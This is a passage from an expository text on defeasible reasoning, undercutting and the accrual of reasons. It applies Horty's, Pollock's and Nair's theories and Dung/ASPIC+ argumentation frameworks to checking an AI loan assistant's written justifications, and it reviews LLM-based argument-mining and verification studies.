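No other scenario is proper. The fault rule is binding whichever scenario we start from, so every proper scenario must contain it. The fault rule excludes the payments rule, which leaves nothing to oppose the income rule. Adding B to the facts therefore removes the support for the assistant's original justification, that two missed payments outweigh a steady income.

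The approval comes from the income. If we delete I, the only proper scenario contains just the fault rule, and neither approval nor rejection follows. The explanation "Approved because the missed payments were our fault" would therefore fail the check, unless the bank also had a rule that approves applicants when there are no reasons against them.

An undercutter can itself be undercut. Suppose the bank repaired the fault, told the applicant, and allowed a month to pay without penalty, but the applicant still didn't pay. We can represent these facts as N and add a notice rule, N → Out(fault rule). The only proper scenario now contains the payments rule and the notice rule. The notice rule excludes the fault rule, so nothing excludes the payments rule. The payments rule therefore defeats the income rule again, and the bank rejects the application.

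A stronger rule could also oppose the fault rule directly. For example, a regulator might have ruled that payments missed through a bank fault still count, which gives a rule with the conclusion ¬Out(payments rule). Nair and Horty call this an undercutter rebutter. The verdict is again rejection, but the fault is still a reason for discounting the payments, although the regulator's ruling outweighs it. After the notice, the fault is no reason at all. An explanation could therefore give the right verdict but be wrong about whether the fault was outweighed or cancelled.

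### Weakening a reason, and weakening it to nothing

Some facts make a reason count for less without cancelling it. In Nair and Horty's example, Eric and Susan are looking at Tweety from a distance. Eric says Tweety is a bird, and Susan says he isn't. If you learn that Eric has poor vision, his word counts for less, perhaps little enough that you believe Susan. If you learn instead that Susan has especially good vision, her word counts for more. Nair and Horty credit this observation to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whose 2004 book *Ethics Without Principles* discusses both effects.

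If the bank caused only one of the applicant's two missed payments, this might weaken the payments as a reason enough for the income to outweigh them. If the applicant has just received a permanent contract, this might strengthen the income as a reason enough to outweigh the payments. The obvious way to formalise either fact is a rule concluding that Eric's rule, which relies on the payments, is weaker than Susan's, which relies on the income. Both facts then lead to approval through the same priority statement, which doesn't show whether one reason was weakened or the other strengthened. The difference matters when there is a third consideration, such as a large existing debt, because the contract helps the income outweigh the debt and the bank's error does not. A checker can capture this only if someone has written down how each fact affects the other comparisons.

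This system orders reasons without assigning them numbers, so an unopposed reason cannot be weakened. For example, Eric's poor vision makes no difference if Susan says nothing. In his 2001 paper, Pollock uses degrees of justification and argues that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still make it less justified. Prakken and Horty note that he was never fully sure this account was right.

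If reasons can be weakened, undercutting a reason may just be weakening it until it has no force. Dancy asks why a reason that can be attenuated should not also be "reduced to nothing". The philosopher Mark Schroeder calls undercutting an extreme case of attenuation, and Stephen Perry describes exclusionary reasons as giving other reasons zero weight. Horty once held this view too. In his 2006 draft, he sets a threshold priority, τ, and treats any rule below τ as excluded. Drug 1 then supports the conclusion δ₁ < τ. This approach adds little to the theory, which already allows rules whose conclusion is that one priority is lower than another.

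The trouble comes from the transitivity axiom. If δ < τ and δ′ < δ, then δ′ < τ, so excluding one rule also excludes every weaker rule. Horty calls this downward closure and gives two cases, identical in form, that pull in opposite directions:

- A mathematician reports a proof of a conjecture. A more reliable colleague reports a proof that the conjecture is false. A third, more reliable than both, says the second is too unreliable to trust. You should presumably stop trusting the first one too.
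- A captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore the major. The captain's order seems to stand, although captains rank below majors.

The loan is like the second case. The income rule ranks below the payments rule, so under the threshold theory the bank's error puts both rules below τ. The applicant's income then stops counting because of a fault in the bank's payment system, and no approval follows unless the bank withdraws its ranking. This is a good reason to prefer Horty's later theory, in which Out(δ) has no effect on weaker rules. Where downward closure is right, as with the mathematicians, one can add it to the facts: (Out(δ) ∧ δ′ < δ) ⊃ Out(δ′).

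### Whether a weak reason can exclude a strong one

A weaker rule can never rebut a stronger one, but in Horty's theory it can exclude a stronger one. Pollock disagreed about exclusion. In the version of his system that Prakken and Horty set out, an argument step of strength s defeats a step of strength s′ only if s ≥ s′, and this applies to undercutters too. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable, tells you that Eric is unreliable. As Nair and Horty observe, the two are talking about different things, so it is hard to see why their relative strength should matter. Still, it seems odd that Rachael's statement could exclude the testimony of a more reliable witness.

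Pollock argued that a belief unjustified by one standard must be unjustified by every higher standard. Weak excluders violate this principle. By a low standard, you listen to Rachael, set Eric's statement aside, and have no reason to think Tweety is a bird. If the standard rises enough that Rachael no longer qualifies as a source, Eric's statement counts again. Horty accepts this consequence and compares it to the different standards of evidence in law. In his example, a tribunal that hears a jailhouse informer may have to discount a good witness, while a stricter court that refuses to hear the informer would believe that witness. Thomason makes a similar point in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, where he writes that refusing to use weak defaults can force a skeptic to believe things that a less skeptical person might reject.

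Horty's answer is persuasive for witnesses but less so for officers, since a captain shouldn't be able to cancel a major's order by telling you to ignore it. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the stronger rule in its own conclusion: Major's order → (Act ∧ ¬Out(this rule)). He gives the scenario containing the major's rule as the proper one, but by the definitions above, the scenario containing only the captain's rule is proper too. It excludes the major's rule, and an excluded rule is not triggered, so it can't defeat the captain's. Putting the protection in a separate rule, Major's order → ¬Out(major's rule), and ranking that rule above the captain's solves the problem, because nothing excludes the separate rule.

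*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) objects to the use of undercutting in law. It argues that undercutting in ASPIC+, a widely used system for structured arguments, ignores priorities, even though anyone who claims in court that a norm doesn't apply must give reasons. The paper replaces each undercutter with a higher-priority norm that has the same premise as the original norm and the opposite conclusion. This restores priorities but loses Pollock's distinction between undercutting and rebutting. With the red lights on, looking red would become a reason to think the object is not red. An applicant with no income would get the loan because the bank had caused the missed payments.

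In the loan example, the worry about weak excluders is often about the evidence. If the applicant's statement is the only evidence that the bank was at fault, the checker shouldn't enter B as a fact. It can instead use a default rule from the applicant's statement to B, which a stronger rule based on the bank's system logs can rebut. The fault rule is then triggered only if B isn't rebutted.

Reasons that exclude themselves are harder to deal with. If Eric says he is unreliable and you believe him, you have to exclude the rule that made you believe him. If you don't believe him, nothing excludes that rule, so you should have believed him. Nair and Horty acknowledge that Horty's theory doesn't handle this case, whereas Pollock's does. The failure can spread, because a theory with no proper scenario has no extensions, whatever else it contains. Pollock made this objection to Reiter's default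 logic, arguing that a self-defeating argument shouldn't affect the status of unrelated ones. One sentence like Eric's in a long machine-written justification could leave a checker without a result for any part of it, so the checker would need to find and isolate such sentences first.

### Undercutting in justification logic

Pandžić (2019), in *Reifying Default Reasons in Justification Logic*, argues that undercutting needs a richer language. Justification logic, first developed to describe mathematical proofs, has formulas t : F, meaning that t is a reason justifying F. Pandžić adds default rules to it. Given t : F, such a rule lets you conclude (u · t) : G, provided that this is consistent with what you already have. The term u · t records both the starting reason, t, and the step from F to G, u. Each rule has an underlying "warrant", u : (F → G), meaning that u justifies the step.

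In one example, a KLM Boeing 737 is waiting to take off. A source reports a 35-knot crosswind on the default runway, and this type of aircraft usually may not take off in such a wind. If r is the reason for believing the report and s is the step from the crosswind to a delay, then (s · r) justifies the conclusion that the flight is delayed. Then you learn that an SAS 737 has not been delayed, which suggests that a runway in another direction is available. This gives you a reason for ¬[s : (Crosswind → Delayed)], which denies the warrant for inferring a delay from the crosswind. You still have your reason to believe the wind report, and you have not yet concluded that the flight is on time, though a separate rule can let you infer that from the availability of the other runway.

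Pandžić compares this with Reiter's original logic, where the crosswind rule has to include the condition that no alternative runway is available. He sees two drawbacks. Whoever writes the rule must anticipate every exception, and there may be infinitely many. A defeated reason also cannot be reinstated, even if the alternative runway turns out to be full.

Neither drawback affects Horty's theory. The payments rule contains no clause about bank faults, and both the antidote and the notice to the applicant restore a defeated reason. Pandžić makes a narrower criticism, that Horty's undercut is "only a predicate" marking a rule as excluded. Out(δ) labels a rule, while denying the warrant shows which inference has failed.

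This matters most in long justifications. By Pandžić's definition, a reason undercuts a term t if it denies any warrant that t contains, so you can see from the term which steps a conclusion depends on. Horty's theory would usually give the same result, since excluding an early rule leaves later rules without their premises, but an auditor would have to reconstruct the chain of rules. For a justification as short as the loan assistant's, the extra notation probably isn't worth it.

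In *Structured argumentation dynamics*, Pandžić adds undermining, an attack on an argument's starting premise. If the bank's records were wrong and the applicant had paid on time, that would undermine the reason for rejection. In Horty's theory, one would simply remove M from the facts. This leads to approval, as the bank's error does, but the notice to the applicant would no longer restore the rejection because there would be no missed payments to count.

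## Adding up reasons that point the same way

Suppose the loan applicant has a second reason in her favour besides her income: she has worked for the same employer for twelve years. Suppose also that her missed payments outrank each of these reasons. In Horty's system, the payments rule defeats the income rule and the employment rule separately, so the bank rejects her. She could fairly object that nobody has compared the missed payments with her two reasons together.

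### Weighing on a scale

Her objection treats reasons as weights on a scale. Benjamin Franklin described a version of this method in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to accept a job. Franklin listed reasons in two columns, Pro and Con, over three or four days. He then estimated their weights and crossed out groups that balanced, such as two cons against three pros. He based his decision on the reasons left over. He called this "moral or prudential algebra", though he admitted that nobody can measure reasons as precisely as algebraic quantities.

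The philosopher John Broome gives the modern version of Franklin's procedure, in which each reason has a numerical weight and you ought to do something if the weights in favour add up to more than the weights against. Broome also allows a more general version, in which the weights need not be numbers or be added together. Horty complains in *Reasons as Defaults* that this general version leaves unspecified what the weights are and how they combine. Without those details, you can't carry it out as you can Franklin's procedure, though Franklin's may give wrong answers.

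Nair and Horty add that reasons have to be weighed in a certain order, which a scale doesn't provide. Suppose you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. You need to weigh the rescue against the lunch only if you can't do both. Whether you can may depend on what transport is available, and you may have conflicting reasons about that too. You have to settle the transport question first. Otherwise you might decide that you ought to do both, and then infer that both must be possible because "ought" implies "can".

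Giving each reason a single fixed weight also causes problems when there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* discusses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. Avoiding the burns seems to justify watching rather than saving the child, and saving a child matters far more than keeping a promise. Yet you may not stand and watch when you could keep your promise.

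No single number for watching fits all of this, so the entry lets the weight of a reason depend on the alternative. Avoiding burns might count for 500 when watching is compared with the rescue but 0 when it is compared with the café, because you avoid burns at the café too. A bank that can also offer a smaller loan may face the same problem, since the risk of a large loss is a strong reason to reject an application rather than grant the full loan, but a much weaker reason to reject it rather than offer the smaller one.

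### Two aunts and two symptoms

The best argument for weights comes from cases like the applicant's. In Nair and Horty's example, Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would stay at home if only one of his aunts, Olive or Petunia, were going, but both are going, and seeing both is worth the trip. Philosophers call this combining of reasons accrual. If we write one rule for each aunt and rank the inconvenience above each of them, Horty's system wrongly implies that Max should stay at home.

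One can fix the example by adding a fourth rule, Olive ∧ Petunia → Go, and ranking it above the inconvenience. But then we need to know how the new reason relates to the old ones. The pleasure of seeing both aunts presumably has something to do with the pleasure of seeing each. If the joint reason derives its strength from the separate ones, however, we need an explanation of how, and Nair and Horty knew of no successful one.

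A medical example shows why reasons that point the same way can't simply be added up. One symptom suggests a disease that Drug A treats, and another suggests a different disease that Drug A also treats, so each symptom is a reason to give the drug. Together, though, the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which Drug A is the wrong treatment. A scale can't model this, because adding weight to one pan never tips the scale towards the other.

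Similar cases arise with reasons for belief. In an example from Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016), John and Bill dislike each other and rarely attend the same party. Learning that John will come is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will, and so is learning that Bill will come. Nair shows that each fact alone can support this conclusion almost as strongly as you like, even though the two together rule it out.

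Reasons can also overlap. The fact that shooting someone would cause pain and the fact that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to do it, but adding them would count the same pain twice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers universally reject the view that reasons always add up. It reports a narrower principle from the philosopher Chris Tucker, under which only fundamental reasons that don't overlap add up, and only while everything that affects their weights stays fixed.

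### The loan in numbers

A bank might give a loan applicant's steady income a weight of +1.0, long employment +0.8 and missed payments −1.5. If the bank adds the weights, the sum is +0.3 and it approves the loan. If it uses the weights only to rank the reasons in pairs, it rejects the loan, because the missed payments (1.5) outweigh the income (1.0) and the employment (0.8) separately. Horty's revised definition of defeat doesn't change this second result, because it never lets weaker rules jointly defeat a stronger one.

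Suppose the loan assistant writes, "Rejected because the missed payments outweigh the income and also outweigh the employment." This justification is supported under pairwise priorities but not under addition, even though every comparison in it is correct. A checker therefore has to specify its combination rule before it marks a justification as unsupported.

The assistant could remove the ambiguity by writing that the missed payments outweigh the income and employment together. A checker can formalise this with a joint rule, Income ∧ Employment → Approve, ranked below the payments rule. The pairwise ranking alone would not settle the joint comparison, because it is the same whether the missed payments weigh −1.5 or −2.0, and at −2.0 the sum would also give a rejection.

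### What determines the strength of a combination

Pollock denied that reasons for belief accrue. In his example, two people each say that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. Pollock thought that whether the second report adds support depends on the community. Agreement makes the report more likely to be true if people speak independently, but less likely if they confirm each other's statements only when the statements are fabricated. The relevant probability, that a report is true given that both people make it, cannot be calculated from the reliability of each witness alone, so Pollock treated joint testimony as a single new reason. If there are just two undefeated arguments for a conclusion, he gave the conclusion the strength of the stronger argument.

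Under that rule, the case for approving the loan has a strength of 1.0 and loses to the case against, which has a strength of 1.5. But Pollock accepted something like accrual for reasons for action. So it matters whether the applicant's income and employment are evidence that she will repay or reasons to lend to her, and a typical written explanation won't make this clear. His view of evidence also requires someone to supply a new probability for every combination of it. Verheij objected in 1995 that arguments do accrue, and built a system in which groups of arguments can defeat other groups. By 2001 Pollock still rejected accrual, but had conceded that several defeaters could sometimes together defeat an argument that none could defeat alone.

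Mark Schroeder's 2007 book *Slaves of the Passions* assigns weights directly to sets of reasons. This handles the aunts and the symptoms equally well, because a set can have any weight, but it doesn't explain the weight of a set by the weights of its members. Nair finds this hard to accept, and points to a pattern that such a theory would leave unexplained. A reason can outweigh each of two reasons but not their combination, yet there seem to be no cases where a fact undercuts each of two reasons but not their combination.

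Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005), asks what any theory of accrual should respect. He proposes three principles:

- A combination is sometimes weaker than its parts. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain makes the heat more bearable.
- A combination replaces its parts. If heat and rain together lose to some reason for jogging, the rain can't then defeat that reason by itself.
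- Flawed reasons stay out of the combination. If one of two witnesses turns out to be unreliable, only the other's testimony counts.

The last principle is a problem for joint rules like the one for the aunts. If a joint rule covers two witnesses, it still applies after one of them is discredited unless someone writes a further exception, and each additional combination of witnesses needs its own exception. Prakken's alternative tests each reason separately and combines only those that survive. For the loan, a checker would first verify that the employment record is genuine, and only then compare the employment and income with the missed payments.

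Prakken's 2005 model considers every subset of the reasons for a conclusion, so ten reasons produce 1,023 combinations. *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken 2019) avoids this by collecting the surviving arguments for each conclusion into a set and comparing the sets. It applies this method to a Dutch bill on minimum sentences, with three arguments for the bill and two against. If objections defeat two of the supporting arguments, and larger sets rank higher (an assumption made only for illustration), the remaining argument loses to the two against. In general, the user supplies the ranking, and the model doesn't calculate the strength of a combination, which Prakken had already argued is impossible in general.

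Nair tries to keep the idea that reasons add up by limiting which reasons it applies to. In his main example, a film and a restaurant lie across a bridge with a $25 toll. If the film is worth $20 and the restaurant $15, neither alone justifies the toll, but together they do. If the restaurant's only sitting is at the same time as the film, the two reasons no longer add up. Nair argues that they are reasons to cross the bridge only because they are reasons to do something on the other side. He suggests that only reasons that don't depend on other reasons in this way, which he calls non-derivative, add up.

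Adding only non-derivative reasons blocks the counterexamples, but it also excludes the original case, where the reasons from the film and the restaurant are just as derivative and still add up. Nair tentatively suggests adding the non-derivative reasons for different acts when you can do both. When doing one act makes the other harder, he suggests using the probability of managing the second to discount the total.

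Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, takes a more exact approach based on probability. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, one measure of the support that E gives H is:

l(H, E) = log [Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | ¬H)]

If people who repay are twice as likely to have a steady income as people who don't, then a steady income has a strength of 1.0, using logarithms to base 2, as a reason to believe the applicant will repay. Long employment, with a strength of 0.8, is about 1.74 times as likely among people who repay. Missed payments, with a strength of −1.5, are about 2.83 times as likely among people who don't.

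If two pieces of evidence, E and E′, are independent given H and also given ¬H, their strengths add up. Independence given H means that Pr(E ∧ E′ | H) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(E′ | H), and the same holds for ¬H. The likelihood ratio for both pieces together is therefore the product of their separate likelihood ratios. Strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the product becomes a sum. Without independence, the total strength is the strength of E plus the strength E′ adds once E is known.

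Steady income and long employment are surely not independent, since people who keep a job for twelve years usually have a steady income. Suppose the employment contributes only 0.4 once the bank knows about the income. If the missed payments still count for −1.5, the total is 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the evidence now counts against repayment. Even a positive total would show only that the evidence has made repayment more likely, which may not be enough for the bank to lend.

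This is the clearest proposal about when addition works, but it needs probabilities that a written explanation rarely contains. Extending it to reasons for action requires a further assumption. One option is the view of the philosophers Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star that a reason to act is evidence that you ought to act. Nair points out that if we accept this, we may not be able to say that your reasons also explain what you ought to do.

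### Weighted reasons for explainable AI

Some AI researchers have tried to put numbers into the logic itself. Some argumentation systems calculate a strength for each argument, and Hornischer and Leitgeb represent reasons as vectors. Pandžić and Graff (2024), in *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI*, attach weights to the terms that stand for reasons in justification logic. They want to lay the foundations for a neuro-symbolic system, which would combine neural networks with explicit logic and make inferences that people can explain by citing reasons.

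They propose two methods. One builds on Pandžić's earlier default justification logic, which handles conflicting reasons without ranking the rules. This method extends a consistent set of reasons and conclusions as far as possible and derives the weights solely from this process. In the loan case, such a set could contain either the income and the employment or the missed payments, but not all three, because they support conflicting conclusions.

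The other method applies all the available reasons for or against a proposition at once and lets them interact directly, which is closer to Franklin's two columns. It seems better suited to the applicant's objection because it compares the missed payments with both of her reasons together.

Pandžić and Graff argue that the two methods show their approach to be "intuitive and promising". Their abstract mentions no implementation or experiment, so the case for the methods is still theoretical. No one has yet shown that either method can assign sensible weights to reasons in text written by a language model.

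### Ties and reasons that cannot be compared

Giving reasons numerical weights makes every pair of them comparable, which is doubtful. Nair and Horty cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Duty to country and duty to family seem too different for either to be stronger, or for the two to be equal. Their example about reasons for belief is an election in an isolated district, where a poll favours one candidate and an experienced local politician confidently predicts that the other will win. The poll may rest on assumptions that don't fit the district, and the politician may have missed a recent change of opinion.

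Other reasons are comparable but equally strong. You might accidentally promise each of two identical twins a private dinner tonight, and they would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. Or, just before your phone dies, two equally reliable friends might text you at the same moment to say where they will both be waiting, but name different restaurants.

Horty's ordering represents both situations the same way, ranking neither rule above the other. One difference appears when you slightly improve one side. If one twin would be a little more disappointed than the other, that should decide where you have dinner, but a slightly better post in the Free French would probably not settle the student's question. If the loan assistant describes its reasons as exactly balanced, a small extra reason for approval, such as modest savings, should be decisive, but if it describes them as impossible to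 compare, the savings may change nothing. A scale that gives each reason one number can represent only the tie. Nair suggests that giving each reason a set of numbers, or using different kinds of numbers for different kinds of reasons, might also represent reasons that can't be compared.

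## Turning a written explanation into arguments that can be checked

A person translated the loan justification into rules by hand. A bank that issues thousands of explanations would need a program to do this. The program has to find the claims in the text, work out which ones support or attack which others, and supply any premises the writer left unstated. A solver, a program that computes logical consequences, then works out which arguments to accept, and the checker compares the result with the model's answer. The solver is exact, so most mistakes come from the translation.

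### Arguments as a graph

A written explanation is usually translated into an argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It is a pair ⟨Args, Att⟩, where Args is a set of arguments and Att ⊆ Args × Args lists which arguments attack which. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on the content of the arguments.

The most cautious way to choose acceptable arguments gives the grounded extension:

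1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers you have all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any argument that remains is undecided.

Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. An argument a is in F(S) if, for every b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, you reach it by computing F(∅), then F(F(∅)), and so on until the set stops growing.

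The loan case, with the bank's fault and the later notice, has four arguments:

- **Income:** the applicant has a steady income, so approve.
- **Payments:** she missed two payments, so reject.
- **Fault:** the bank caused the missed payments, so they don't count.
- **Notice:** the bank repaired the fault, told her and gave her a month to pay, so the fault is no excuse.

Notice attacks Fault, Fault attacks Payments, and Payments attacks Income. Income doesn't attack Payments, because the bank ranks missed payments higher. Nothing attacks Notice, so F(∅) = {Notice}. Notice defends Payments against Fault, so the next step gives {Notice, Payments}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the verdict is rejection. Without Notice, the steps give {Fault} and then {Fault, Income}, so the verdict is approval. Horty's theory gave the same two verdicts.

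If Income and Payments are the only arguments and the bank has no ranking, they attack each other, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. Two other kinds of extension can accept arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. A set is admissible if its members don't attack one another and it defends them all. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of a larger admissible set. A stable extension is a set whose members don't attack one another but do attack every argument outside the set. Here {Income} and {Payments} are each both preferred and stable, like the two proper scenarios for Nixon.

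### Building the graph with ASPIC+

Dung's framework takes the arguments and attacks as given. ASPIC+, which Henry Prakken, Sanjay Modgil and others developed, builds them from premises and rules. Some premises are axioms, which nothing can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises. Some rules are strict, so their conclusions always follow, and the others are defeasible, like default rules. An argument is a tree that leads from premises through rules to a conclusion.

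There are three ways to attack an argument. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, use the example "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Saying that the lawn isn't wet undermines the argument by attacking its premise. Saying that the sprinkler ran overnight undercuts it by attacking the step from the premise to the conclusion. To rebut it, you would attack the conclusion, perhaps with a weather station's record of a dry night. (Pirozelli and colleagues call the first of these a rebuttal, because they distinguish only between attacks on claims and attacks on inferences.)

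Undermining and rebutting attacks succeed unless the attacker is weaker than its target, while undercutting attacks succeed regardless of strength, as exclusion does in Horty's theory. The successful attacks become the arrows of a Dung framework.

Here is the loan in ASPIC+, before the bank sends any notice:

1. The premises are I (steady income), M (missed payments) and B (the bank's fault). M is an ordinary premise because the credit record could be wrong. The other two are axioms.
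2. The defeasible rules are r₁: I ⇒ Approve, r₂: M ⇒ ¬Approve, and r₃: B ⇒ ¬r₂, where ¬r₂ means that r₂ doesn't apply here. The bank ranks r₂ above r₁.
3. Chaining premises and rules gives the arguments Income, Payments and Fault.
4. Income and Payments rebut each other, but only the attack by Payments succeeds, because r₂ is stronger.
5. Fault undercuts Payments, and nothing attacks Fault.
6. The grounded extension contains Fault and Income, along with the premises, so the verdict is approval.

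The assistant's statement that the missed payments outweigh the income therefore passes the check without B and fails it with B.

When an argument uses several rules, someone has to decide how their strengths determine the strength of the argument. Suppose the bank now ranks the income rule above the payments rule, but infers the income from payslips, which are easy to forge, and so ranks that inference below the payments rule. If the checker compares only the last rule in each argument, Income wins. If it compares their weakest rules, Payments wins. Both comparisons are standard in ASPIC+, so the checker should report which one it used.

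### How the graphs relate to default logic

Dung showed how to turn any theory in Reiter's default logic into an argumentation framework whose stable extensions correspond to the theory's extensions. Default logic has the weakness that some theories have no extensions, and the frameworks for those theories therefore have no stable extensions. For example, Eric's statement that he is unreliable becomes an argument that attacks itself. A stable extension can't contain this argument, and if no other argument attacks it, the framework has no stable extension.

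The grounded extension is a good choice for long machine-written explanations. It always exists, and it leaves Eric's argument undecided, along with any argument whose status depends on his, while settling the rest of the text as usual.

The checker also doesn't accept floating conclusions, which are conclusions that follow whichever of two conflicting arguments is accepted. If two credit agencies contradict each other about which debt an applicant failed to repay, their reports attack each other and neither is accepted, so the checker doesn't conclude that the applicant defaulted. This caution also blocks reasonable conclusions, such as that Brygt Rykkje likes skating when one argument supports his being Dutch, a conflicting one supports his being Norwegian, and people of both nationalities usually like skating.

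When some rules have priority over others, argumentation and Horty's theory can give different results. Suppose a bank has enough money to fund both Ann and Cal, but not Bo together with either of them. Cal's application is the strongest and Ann's is the weakest. Under Horty's simple definition of defeat, Cal's rule defeats Bo's, but Bo's rule is still triggered and defeats Ann's, so only Cal gets a loan. In a Dung framework, Cal's argument defeats Bo's, so no undefeated argument opposes Ann's, and both Ann and Cal get loans. The second result seems better, since the bank won't fund Bo anyway.

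### Finding the arguments in the text

Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that prompts a language model separately for each step. It first lists the claims in a text and identifies the main conclusion. It then identifies which claims support or attack that conclusion, which support or attack those claims, and so on. In later steps, it attaches any leftover claims, adds unstated premises, and determines whether each attack targets a claim or an inference.

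One step is to decide whether premises support a conclusion jointly or independently. For the applicant with a steady income and twelve years in one job, this would determine whether her missed payments have to outweigh both reasons together or only one at a time.

Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, use a simpler format called bipolar assumption-based argumentation, which records support as well as attack. They chose it over ASPIC+ partly because ASPIC+ would have required their classifier to sort pairs of claims into six classes instead of three. The format doesn't distinguish between kinds of attack, so it can record that the bank's fault attacks the rejection, but not whether the fault cancels the missed payments or is itself a reason to approve.

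The table gives extraction scores out of 100. All are F1 scores, which penalise both missed items and false ones, except the 80.6, which is accuracy.

| System and texts | Finding the claims | Finding the relations |
|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues, 42 short textbook arguments | 75.7 | 80.6 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, abstracts of medical trials | 59.7 | 20.8 (51.5 if given the correct claims) |
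| Pirozelli and colleagues, student essays | 33.0 | 0.4 (22.9 if given the correct claims) |
| Cakar and Kristensson, student essays | 87.0 | Not reported |
| Cakar and Kristensson, short argumentative texts | Correct claims supplied | 81 |

Much of the gap between the scores of 33.0 and 87.0 on the same collection of essays probably reflects annotation habits rather than understanding. Cakar and Kristensson trained their model on essays from this collection, so it could learn where the annotators start and end a claim. Pirozelli and colleagues only prompted theirs, and the scoring counted only exact matches. The relation scores are more worrying, because they stay low on the essays even when the system is given the correct claims. Both teams used models no newer than GPT-5, so current ones may do better.

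Even 80% accuracy is low when a verdict depends on several relations. If a system gets each of five relations right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about a third of the time. Some errors don't change the verdict, but missing the arrow from Fault to Payments reverses the loan decision. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that results varied considerably between runs on the same text, so running the extraction several times would at least show which arrows are unstable.

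Long explanations are also slow to process. Cakar and Kristensson's classifier looks at each pair of claims in both directions, so 20 claims require 380 classifications. Cakar and Kristensson think the last argument in a document is unlikely to concern the first, so the classifier can save time by comparing only claims from nearby sections. This is risky for justifications, because a bank's letter may well begin with the refusal and mention the bank's own payment fault at the end.

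Most developers ask another language model to check the graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 112 human-annotated graphs, into which they inserted defects such as a missing field or a circle of claims supporting one another. The model caught at least 96% of each type of defect in at least one of three runs. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. It objected more often to correct graphs that contained exceptions (13.8%) than to those that didn't (5.6%), and it sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. This mistake is especially serious for a checker of reasons, since the bank's fault is a premise of this kind.

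Bąba and Chudziak recommend checking for structural defects with ordinary code, which takes about a millisecond, then running an ASPIC+ solver, and using a language model only for what remains. They haven't built the solver stage, but it would flag any graph whose main claim comes out defeated or undecided. This makes sense if the original argument was good, but if someone is auditing a bad explanation, a defeated main claim may be a sign that the extraction worked.

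### When the extractor improves the argument

People leave out premises that they think are obvious, so a checker that did not add any would reject almost every explanation. One of the textbook arguments is that a teacher will have to approve all students because failing them would cost the college tuition fees. Pirozelli and colleagues' system added the premises that the board would act to prevent failures and that the teacher must obey the board. Neither premise is in the text, but both are reasonable readings of it.

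The same step can make an explanation pass when it should fail. Suppose the assistant writes only "Rejected because of two missed payments", and the bank has no policy on how missed payments compare with income. The extracting model might add "missed payments outweigh a steady income" to connect the reason to the verdict. The graph then yields a rejection, and the explanation passes because of a ranking that neither the assistant nor the bank stated.

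*ReviewScore* (2025) describes a system for finding misinformed comments in peer reviews. A language model reconstructs a reviewer's argument and translates it into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. Only if it does, a model then judges whether the reconstruction matches the original text. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every reconstruction was valid, and human annotators gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for matching the text. The reviewers probably did not all argue validly, though. When a system keeps only valid reconstructions, their validity doesn't show whether the original arguments were good.

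Such a loop is still useful if someone then examines the premises, because it turns a gap in the reasoning into a sentence a reader can reject. *ARGIR*, a research tool for analysing arguments, explicitly makes such repairs by adding premises that make a conclusion provable and editing attacks so that an argument becomes acceptable. This helps someone drafting an argument, but an auditor should run the check twice, once with only the stated reasons and the bank's own rules, and once with the additions. If only the second run yields the verdict, the report should list the additions needed to reach it.

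### Comparing the result with the answer

Galitsky's *Discourse based argumentation analysis for LLM verification* describes a system that carries out the whole process for medical diagnoses. A language model writes out its reasoning as a defeasible logic program, which contains strict and defeasible rules. One rule infers gout from high uric acid and inflammation on one side of the body, and another infers immune arthritis from symmetrical inflammation and fever. If the solver concludes immune arthritis but the model answered gout, Galitsky counts the answer as a hallucination. The mismatch could equally come from a translation error, because a language model also wrote the rules.

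The way this system assigns strength is also doubtful. It treats the main point of a sentence as strict and the supporting detail as defeasible. In one example, a diagnosis of pneumonia still stands after the X-ray evidence for it is gone. In a justification, the conclusion should depend on the evidence, however confidently the writer states it.

Galitsky tested the system on question-and-answer pairs, half of which he corrupted by adding incompatible facts. On the set derived from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-5 alone scored an F1 of 0.53 at spotting the corrupted pairs. Adding the argument checker raised this to 0.72, and adding the sentence-based strengths raised it to 0.78. The gain is large, but inserted contradictions are probably easier to catch than the flaw in a real explanation whose reasons are true but don't quite support its answer.

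Cakar and Kristensson add a simpler check. Their system loads known facts from a file into the graph as arguments that can attack claims but can't be attacked by them. A bank could load its payment records this way, and the checker would flag any explanation that misstates them.

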